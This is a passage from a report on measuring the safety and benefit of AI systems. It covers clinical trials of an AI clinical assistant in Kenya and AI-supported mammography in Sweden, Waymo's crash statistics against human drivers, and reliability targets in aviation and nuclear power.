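The reversal likely occurred because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other group, while another clinic supplied 90 and 585. Suppose treatment fails for 1% of patients at an easy clinic and 4% at a hard one, and the tool cuts these rates to 0.8% and 3%. If 4,000 of the 5,000 patients without the tool attend the easy clinic and the rest attend the hard one, treatment fails for 80 of them. If 4,000 of the 5,000 patients with the tool attend the hard clinic and the rest attend the easy one,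 it fails for 128, even though the tool lowered the failure rate at both clinics.

#### Why the trial didn't find a benefit

Treatment failures were rare, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall by half, from 2% to 1%. A tool that prevented one failure in five would be well worth its cost of four US cents per patient, but detecting such an effect takes far more people. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the usual formula is:

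patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The failure rates without and with the tool are p₁ and p₂, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and the usual 5% limit on false positives. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.6%:

7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0157) ÷ 0.000016 ≈ 17,300 patients per group

A design effect of 1.5 raises this to about 26,000 per group, or 52,000 in all, more than five times the size of the Kenyan trial. The same formula gives only about 2,300 per group for a fall from 2% to 1%. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients for hospital stays and deaths, which are rarer still.

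The trial's fourteen-day follow-up was also short. If the clinician had sent the baby with the heart defect home and his cold had cleared up, his treatment would probably have counted as a success. But longer follow-up might not have changed the result much for some other conditions. For instance, clinicians with the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure, so there was no extra treatment whose benefits could appear later.

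The panel reviewed 1,000 cases with a red alert and considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. But clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. This would explain a small effect, but the result still counts because clinicians elsewhere will ignore advice too.

Penda audits its clinicians regularly, so its care may already have been good enough to leave little room for improvement. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* reports a similar result from a recent trial. Where doctors already found many adenomas, AI help was non-inferior but not superior, and the extra finds were mostly tiny. Many of Penda's patients also had illnesses that clear up by themselves, as Alastair Denniston, one of the Penda trial's researchers, points out in the University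 of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

The tool may also have no effect on patients' health. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured it, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A small benefit seems more likely than none, and a very large one is unlikely given the trial's results.

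The researchers call the tool safe, which is a stronger claim than the trial can support. In the AI group, 14 patients died or were admitted to hospital, compared with 17 in the other group, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. But the researchers hadn't set a non-inferiority margin for harm, and they acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms.

### The Swedish mammography trial

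In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could safely replace much of the second reading. Software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images with higher scores.

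Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the detection results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the main result, on interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are diagnosed between screenings, or within two years of a woman's last screening, and tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening.

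| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers than those working without it, with 44% fewer readings and almost no additional false positives. The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, was 0.88 times the rate without AI (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit was just below the researchers' preset non-inferiority margin of 1.20, so AI-supported screening met the criterion, but it would have failed with a margin of 1.10.

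In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) weighed the reduced workload against the number of interval cancers and chose a margin that accepts up to 20% more of these cancers. At the control group's rate, that would mean about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. Radiologists are scarce enough that some screening programmes might accept this, but it's a judgement about what women should risk, and statisticians have no special authority to make it.

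The ratio of 0.88 amounts to about 82 interval cancers against 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly describes it as non-significant, but some accounts treat it as a proven 12% reduction. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), a breast radiologist calls it a clinically relevant improvement.

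#### Deaths and overdiagnosis

Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 or so would presumably have been found at a later screening, in which case AI brought the diagnosis forward by a year or two. Some might never have caused illness. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it harms the patient, who may have unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy.

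The evidence is mixed on whether the extra cancers found with AI were dangerous or harmless. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks they suggest a benefit, because most were small and invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. The number of low-grade in situ cancers, which are confined to the milk ducts and often harmless, didn't rise. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. Screening caught 80.5% of all cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, but these sensitivity figures don't resolve the question, because finding a harmless cancer also raises sensitivity.

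Researchers would have to follow both groups for many years to measure overdiagnosis. If AI only finds cancers earlier, the control group's total should eventually match the AI group's. But this comparison could understate overdiagnosis if the Swedish programme adopts AI for everyone, because radiologists would then find harmless cancers in the control group too.

An effect on deaths would take even longer to measure. Most women whose cancer is found at screening survive for many years, so there would be few deaths to compare even among 100,000 women, and a single AI-supported screening would change that number only slightly. The trial also took place at one reading centre, with one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, and it didn't record ethnicity.

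### Deference and lost skill

Radiologists who see an AI's suggestion may follow it when they shouldn't, which psychologists call automation bias. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

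An AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to mark a cancer. Ten British screening readers typically caught 71% of a set of cancers unaided, but only 39% when they worked with an AI that had missed them. In a third study, 44 doctors with 20 hours of training in AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them bad advice, though the study did not test whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

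These experiments probably exaggerate the problem. The suggestions in the first one were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a useful product's would be, and no patient's health depended on the answers. In MASAI, radiologists were told to recall women with the highest 1% of risk scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9% of them. Doctors also defer to people. Another experiment found that wrong advice did about as much damage when doctors thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. In the Swedish programme, the second radiologist normally sees the first one's verdict, so ordinary double reading has the same weakness.

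Doctors who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

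In a comment reported by Scimex, Omer Ahmad of University College London calls this "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling. But it's a before-and-after comparison, so other changes, such as different patients or busier doctors, could explain the fall. It remained after adjusting for some such differences, but a firmer answer would need a trial that randomly assigned doctors to use AI regularly or not, and later compared their unaided work.

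The 2025 study in Kenya found weak evidence of the opposite effect. The share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was a red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study, which suggests that clinicians were learning to avoid the mistakes that trigger these alerts. But this is another before-and-after comparison, and Penda was still adjusting the software in the early weeks.

Loss of skill could bias a randomised trial. In MASAI the same 16 radiologists read scans for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group to read. If using AI had made them worse at reading without it, the control group would have done worse and the AI would have looked better than it was. The control group's detection rate of 5.0 per 1,000 matched the programme's usual rate, so there is no sign that this happened. Randomising clinicians, as the trial in Kenya did, avoids the problem.

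### Slow trials and fast-changing models

MASAI enrolled its first participant in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. It tested version 1.7 of Transpara, which now has a version 2.1. The Kenyan trial of GPT-4o was much quicker, but the model was already several generations old when the results appeared. Hospitals can reasonably question waiting five years for results on software they would no longer buy.

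Part of the wait is unavoidable because interval cancers take up to two years to appear, but researchers can shorten the rest. In an adaptive trial, they review the results at planned points and follow preset rules for stopping early, dropping a version or adding a new one. MASAI included a simple check of this kind. After 80,000 women had enrolled, the researchers could have halted the trial if detection with AI had fallen to 3 per 1,000, and they had a preliminary answer a week after extracting the data. A trial that swapped in each new version would be harder to run because every version would need enough patients of its own. At 17,300 per group, few clinics could enroll enough patients before the next release.

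Registry-based trials save time by using records that a health service already keeps. MASAI's image archive randomised each woman automatically after her mammogram, and the researchers identified cancers partly through the regional cancer registry. Only 0.2% of women opted out, and the trial enrolled over 100,000 in 20 months. This approach suits screening, where registries record the outcome that matters. It would have been less useful in Kenya, where researchers had to phone patients to learn whether they had recovered.

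The most promising approach is to test a way of working instead of a particular model. Penda designed AI Consult so that another model could replace GPT-4o. Many of the trial's lessons concern when alerts appear and whether clinicians act on them, and these should still apply after the model is replaced. The MASAI researchers also plan to store the trial's mammograms so that they can run newer software on them. That would show how a new version sorts the images, but not how radiologists would respond to it.

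A better model may not make the same workflow safer. Clinicians may trust it more and so catch fewer of its remaining mistakes, or it may raise so many valid but minor concerns that they stop reading the alerts. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for one point in time and expect newer models to do better. A reasonable policy would accept a trial of the workflow as evidence for later models if each one first passes a smaller study with real clinicians. It would require a new trial when the software takes over a decision that a person used to make.

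## Measuring the safety of driverless cars on public roads

Evaluators compare how often driverless taxis crash with how often people crash when they drive in the same places, since nobody has run a randomised trial of the taxis. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google, because it has driven hundreds of millions of miles in American cities and publishes its mileage.

### How a crash rate is built

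A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven, so the choice of which crashes and miles to count can greatly change a comparison.

Evaluators comparing driverless cars with human drivers need to use crashes that are recorded in much the same way for both. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required American companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles, and until June 2025 this included any physical contact. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions a report about a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about injuries or about damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report even those crashes. According to an NHTSA estimate that Waymo cites, police never learn of about 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of crashes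 that injure someone. Comparing every reported contact involving a driverless car with only the human crashes known to police would make the driverless car look much worse than it is. Many evaluators therefore concentrate on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, which are more likely to be reported.

Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers must also use the same unit. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A taxi company counts its own vehicles' crashes over its own miles, so the human figure has to count crashed vehicles too. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An evaluator who used 1.9 as the benchmark would conclude that a fleet as safe as human drivers crashed 74% more often than they did.

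Waymo counts only miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat, because a human supervisor might have prevented crashes on the others. It includes miles its cars drive empty between passengers.

The last step is to work out how often human drivers would have crashed on the same streets. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so Waymo leaves them out of both sides of the comparison. It also adjusts for where in a city its taxis go. If half of the taxis' miles are downtown, where human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles, and half are in suburbs, where they have two, the benchmark is four. The unadjusted city average would be only 2.4 if people did 90% of their driving in the suburbs. Waymo can't make the same adjustment for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

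Waymo adjusts the injury crash rate for human drivers to include crashes that police never hear about. If police record 68 of every 100 injury crashes, the true rate is the recorded rate divided by 0.68. The adjustment uses a national estimate, and the share of crashes that police record probably varies between cities.

### How many miles are enough

A fleet that has never had a fatal crash isn't necessarily safe, because it may not have driven far enough to have one. If crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the expected number in n miles is rn, and the chance of having none is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

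e^(−rn) = 0.05

rn = ln 20 ≈ 3

r ≈ 3/n

After a million miles without a crash, for example, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below three per million miles.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this rule to road deaths. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

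Showing a modest improvement takes far longer. Suppose driverless cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. Over 9.2 billion miles, they would cause about 80 deaths instead of 100. A count of 80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63 to 100, so the difference would be of borderline statistical significance. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the fleet would have to drive about 17 billion miles. For a 10% improvement, like the one in RAND's early-deployment scenario, it would need about 70 billion.

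Big improvements are much easier to detect. If the cars caused 80% fewer deaths, about 670 million miles would usually be enough. Evaluators can also get an answer sooner by counting serious injuries, which are more common than deaths.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The approximate counts in the first three rows below are calculated from the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided that Waymo publishes.

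| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

The 95% reduction is based on only three crashes, so it needs a confidence interval. The exact Poisson interval for a count of three runs from 0.62 to 8.77. With an average of 8.77 crashes, there would be a 2.5% chance of three or fewer, and with an average of 0.62, a 2.5% chance of three or more. Dividing these limits by the miles driven gives between 0.2 and 3.2 serious-injury crashes per 100 million miles, compared with about 21 for human drivers. If that benchmark is right, Waymo's cars had between 85% and 99%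 fewer of these crashes.

The count could be slightly low. Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. But even if three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 90%.

The injury figure depends more on the adjustments. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the estimated reduction in injury crashes for Waymo's cars would be 74% instead of 82%. The cars also often drive with nobody inside, which leaves fewer people to injure. Empty cars can't explain most of the difference, because the count includes injuries to people outside the Waymo, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by just as much.

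The reductions for pedestrians and cyclists are good evidence that Waymo isn't making its passengers safer by putting other people at greater risk. The improvement varies more by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes, which now make up nearly half of their injury crashes. The published figures don't show who was at fault in these crashes.

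These comparisons are between Waymo and the average driver, not the careful driver discussed in "Deciding how safe and how beneficial is enough". Researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also compared Waymo with drivers of newer cars, which have better safety equipment. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of newer cars, but both figures rest on only two Waymo injury claims.

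#### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven enough miles to expect a statistically significant result. Data that Teoh and colleagues collected on human drivers in four of Waymo's cities allow a rough estimate. On streets other than freeways, human-driven vehicles were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles.

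Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding car ran into several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, hit a Waymo from behind and was then struck by another car. Both crashes belong in the count because the human figure includes drivers who weren't at fault. A count of two has a confidence interval of 0.2 to 7.2, which includes the six expected at the human rate. The record is therefore consistent with a large reduction in fatal crashes or with none.

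*Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a further death in August 2026, after the period these figures cover. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo.

Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, because the software doesn't speed or drive drunk. But simulating crashes that people caused can't reveal new kinds of crash that only software would cause.

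### The insurance institute's study

Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They started with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, and merging duplicates left 977 incidents. They removed 239 that weren't on a public road, weren't crashes or happened while a person was driving. They also removed two with too little description to judge, which left 736.

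The three researchers then judged from the descriptions whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company's name on the car. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both groups, which made up 22% of the total. Waymo's vehicles were in 89 of the counted crashes, and had no human driver in 64 of those crashes.

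Waymo's driverless cars had covered 50 million miles in that time, so their rate was 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles. Human drivers had about 900,000 police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
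| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin figure means very little, because if Waymo had had one fewer crash there, its rate would have been 48% lower than the human one. Differences in where Waymo and humans drove hardly affect the overall figure. Waymo did most of its driving in Phoenix and San Francisco, while the human total includes a great deal of driving in Los Angeles, but weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove gives a reduction of 67%.

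San Francisco is the most interesting case. The 35% reduction has a confidence interval of about 4% to 58%, and it is much smaller than the reduction Waymo reports there. One reason is probably the benchmark. IIHS used human crashes from the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the dense city itself. The two benchmarks for injury crashes can be compared directly after dividing the IIHS rates by 0.68 to allow for unreported crashes:

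| City | Waymo's benchmark (injury crashes per million miles) | IIHS human rate, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.96 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 2.54 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.09 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.87 |

The two benchmarks agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's is more than three times as high as the IIHS one in San Francisco. A higher figure is reasonable there because crowded streets have more crashes, and the IIHS figure is almost certainly too low for the streets Waymo uses. Still, the size of the gap shows how much the results depend on the adjustment for location. With the IIHS benchmark, Waymo's current injury rate in San Francisco would be 64% below the human rate instead of 90%, which would still be a large improvement.

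#### How far to trust the result

The researchers chose subjectively which crashes to count, but they could check their choices against the federal reports, which mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes they had marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of those marked "no". This suggests that their choices were sensible, but also that they counted some Waymo crashes that nobody reported to police, which would make Waymo look worse than it was.

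Other differences may favour Waymo. Nearly half of its crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Some of that gap reflects where Waymo drives, and crashes on slower roads tend to be less serious. The researchers couldn't adjust for this because they didn't have mileage for each speed limit. Also, 31 of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside, and 81% of the crashes involving empty cars only damaged property, compared with 55% of those involving occupied ones. Part of the study's 81% reduction in injury crashes therefore comes from Waymo's cars carrying fewer people.

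The clearest difference was in rear-end crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 13 times, a rate 40% below that for human-driven cars, though this difference could be due to chance. The study was too small for a reliable comparison of crashes with cyclists. Waymo had three, slightly above the human rate, but the interval ran from 62% lower to more than three times as high. Waymo's later data are much more informative, with 9 cyclist injury crashes where 65 would be expected.

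### Crash reports without mileage

American companies have to report their driverless cars' crashes but not how far the cars drive. Cruise, General Motors's former taxi service, had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS study, but nobody can calculate a crash rate for Cruise or Amazon's Zoox from public data. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and a company with a bad record would have less reason to. The evidence that driverless cars are safer than people therefore applies only to Waymo.

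In an April letter, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require companies to report monthly mileage for each location. It also asked for one up-to-date record per crash, standard descriptions of damage and a ban on redacting entire accounts of crashes. Companies currently have to report whether anyone was operating the car remotely, but the records don't show whether that person was steering the car or only giving it advice.

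NHTSA raised the reporting threshold for minor damage in June 2025. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the reporting rules for driverless and human-driven cars are now more similar, but companies are still more likely than ordinary drivers to report everything they should. IIHS also considers its method unsustainable, because researchers can't keep reading every crash description as the fleets grow.

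#### Comparing types of crash instead

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, works around the missing mileage data by examining what types of crashes driverless cars have rather than how often they crash. The study used a language model to sort federal reports from every company into standard crash types, and compared 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes.

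Two types of crash made up a smaller share of crashes among driverless cars than among human drivers under every definition the study tried. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times. The single-vehicle result is more secure because the language model's mistakes made the difference look smaller than it was. The model's sorting of turning crashes can't be checked against federal records, which don't independently identify them.

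In fairly serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit them. Among human drivers the ratio is one to one, since each such crash has one striking car and one struck car. Teoh and colleagues found no sign that people ran into Waymo's cars unusually often, as they might if the pattern came from the cars braking too sharply.

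Comparing the shares of different crash types can't establish that a fleet is safe. Suppose human drivers have 20 turning crashes and 80 others over some distance. A fleet with 20 turning crashes and 180 others over the same distance would have half the share of turning crashes, but twice as many crashes in total.

Jang also found that the federal data can mislead researchers. Waymo records a driverless car's operator as "none", while Cruise recorded a remote operator, so a search for only "none" returns 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company. Towing is a poor sign of severity because companies tow driverless cars that can't continue by themselves, even if the damage is slight. The companies also write the crash descriptions. In 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle, the language model's classification of the description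 matched only seven times. Jang therefore used the contact records for the rear-end result.

### What crash rates leave out

A car can drive dangerously for a long time without hitting anybody. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. The agency thought similar incidents were likely to have happened before. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars would stop for a school bus but could set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

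Waymo updated the software on all the affected cars by 17 November 2025, but the problem continued. In January 2026 a Waymo in Austin asked a remote worker in Michigan for help near a stopped bus. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. Updating a car's software wouldn't necessarily prevent mistakes by the remote worker advising it.

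Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's update had adequately fixed the school bus violations. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update, according to the filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations for these violations since March.

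Like crashes, these violations should be measured as a rate and compared with the rate for human drivers. Six vehicles passed the stopped bus in Austin, so several human drivers made the same mistake. The useful measure would be violations per stopped bus encountered, for both Waymo and human drivers, but nobody has published it.

Crash rates also leave out the harm done by blocking emergency vehicles. If a driverless car holds up an ambulance without hitting anything, the delay isn't counted, even if the patient dies because of it.

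Even when a car hits someone, the statistics may not show much about how well it drove. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. This counts as one injury crash, as would a bump in a traffic queue that hurt someone. The NTSB and NHTSA both opened investigations, in which they can examine whether the car should have been going more slowly near a school.

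Crash rates per mile also don't reflect changes in the number of miles driven. The effect of Waymo's service on total crashes depends on which trips its taxis replace. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, 100 taxi miles carry about as much risk as 18 miles of human driving. Injury crashes should fall if more than 18 of those 100 miles replace human driving, but would probably rise if nearly all the passengers would otherwise have walked or taken a bus. It therefore doesn't follow that the service could increase crashes overall only if it raised total traffic by more than 80%, as Waymo argues.

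### New roads, new cities and new software

Waymo's published comparison covers only ordinary streets, because its cars haven't driven enough on freeways to compare. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three cars had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing down traffic. Nobody was hurt in the construction closure, but people work on foot in such places, so it was better to discover the problem before it caused an injury. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

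Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice on the same day (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The number of recalls isn't a good measure of safety by itself, because a company that looks hard for faults and fixes them quickly may have more recalls than a careless one. The school-bus case suggests it is better to ask whether a fault happens less often after the fix.

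The results on ordinary streets may carry over to similar cities, because Waymo's injury crash rate varies less between cities than the human benchmark does. Waymo's rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the benchmark varies more than threefold. But Waymo now operates in 15 cities and its figures cover only five, none of which gets much snow.

Insurers make a similar prediction when they price coverage for a new fleet. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, estimates each city's crash rate as a weighted average of its own record and the record elsewhere. Even with 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles, a city's own record got a weight of only 12% to 46%. The model is also designed to give more weight to cities with similar streets, but Jang calculates that detecting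 whether this helps would require data from about twelve cities.

Each new software release may drive differently from the last, which makes the problem harder. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases, since dividing them up would leave too few crashes to compare. Under the 3/n rule, a new release would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers, who have 0.21 such crashes per million miles. Waymo drove about four million miles a week in the first half of 2026, so its whole fleet could cover that distance in less than a month. The same check for fatal crashes would take about 136 million miles, or eight months, and Waymo would probably have replaced the software by then.

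## Aviation and nuclear power, where failures are too rare to count

Waymo's fleet could drive enough miles in about eight months to check its rate of fatal crashes. Nobody can do the same for an airliner's flight controls or a reactor's shutdown system, because their worst failures should be so rare that most fleets never experience one. Engineers in these industries base their case for safety mainly on how they designed and built the system, and machine learning weakens much of that case.

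### One failure in a billion hours

In aviation, a catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such condition on an airliner should occur less than once per billion flight hours. American and European guidance derives this figure from past accidents. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse than this rate of one system-caused accident per ten million hours. They assumed an airliner has about 100 potential catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

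Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meets the target, there is about a one in ten chance that a given failure condition occurs even once in 30 years of flying.

The nearest equivalent for nuclear power is core damage frequency, which is how many times per year of operation a reactor's fuel is expected to overheat badly enough to melt or break up. A common target is less than once in 10,000 years for existing reactors and once in 100,000 years for new ones. Engineers calculate the frequency instead of counting accidents. If a reactor loses its outside power supply once in ten years, and its emergency cooling fails on one in 10,000 such occasions, this route to core damage has a frequency of once in 100,000 years. Engineers add up the frequencies of all the routes they can think of,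 so the total leaves out any they missed.

At least five power reactors have suffered severe core damage in roughly 20,000 years of combined operation: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 years of operation, though the figure pools very different designs, and the three at Fukushima failed after the same tsunami.

### What failure-free testing can show

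Under the 3/n rule used for driverless cars, showing a failure rate below one in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure. One system running continuously would need about 340,000 years. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly only about 100 million hours in its 30 years, so even with no failures it would fall short by a factor of 30.

Littlewood and Strigini examined whether other evidence could fill the gap. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as results come in. In a simple version of their model:

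chance of no failure in the next t hours = (b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t)

Here t₀ is the number of hours of failure-free testing, and b expresses the assessor's earlier confidence as an equivalent number of failure-free hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours of testing, an assessor with no earlier confidence (b = 0) would give the system a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a 0.1% chance of running another million. For the chance of running another million hours to be 50% after the same test, b would have to be 999,000, which means that nearly all of the confidence would have to exist before the test began.

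Fixing faults as testers find them doesn't close the gap, because the most frequent faults tend to appear first and each later fix matters less. By the 40th failure of one command and control system, testers had run the software for 22 times its estimated mean time to failure. By the 130th, the estimate had grown, and they had run the software for 70 times the new figure. A developer's good record doesn't help enough either. If all n earlier products met their targets, Littlewood and Strigini put the next one's chance of doing so at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which is 92% after ten successes. This also assumes that someone could tell whether the ten had met their targets.

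Later research found a better use for figures like 92%, which seem far short of a one-in-a-billion target. In 2013, Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo showed how to combine test results with the probability that software has no dangerous faults. If assessors are 90% sure that it has none, the whole fleet has at least a 90% chance of never suffering a catastrophic software failure. The one-in-a-billion target gives about the same chance for a single failure condition.

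Experience in service also becomes more useful. Let x be the chance that faulty software would survive a given period of use without failing. If the fleet has just survived one such period, its chance of surviving another is:

(0.9 + 0.1x²) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1x)

This is at least 97% for any value of x. A regulator could therefore let a small fleet fly and let it grow as the clean record lengthens. If the next period is much longer than the record so far, the guarantee falls back towards 90%. The assessors also need good grounds for the original 90%, and these must come from how the developers built the software.

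### What these industries rely on instead

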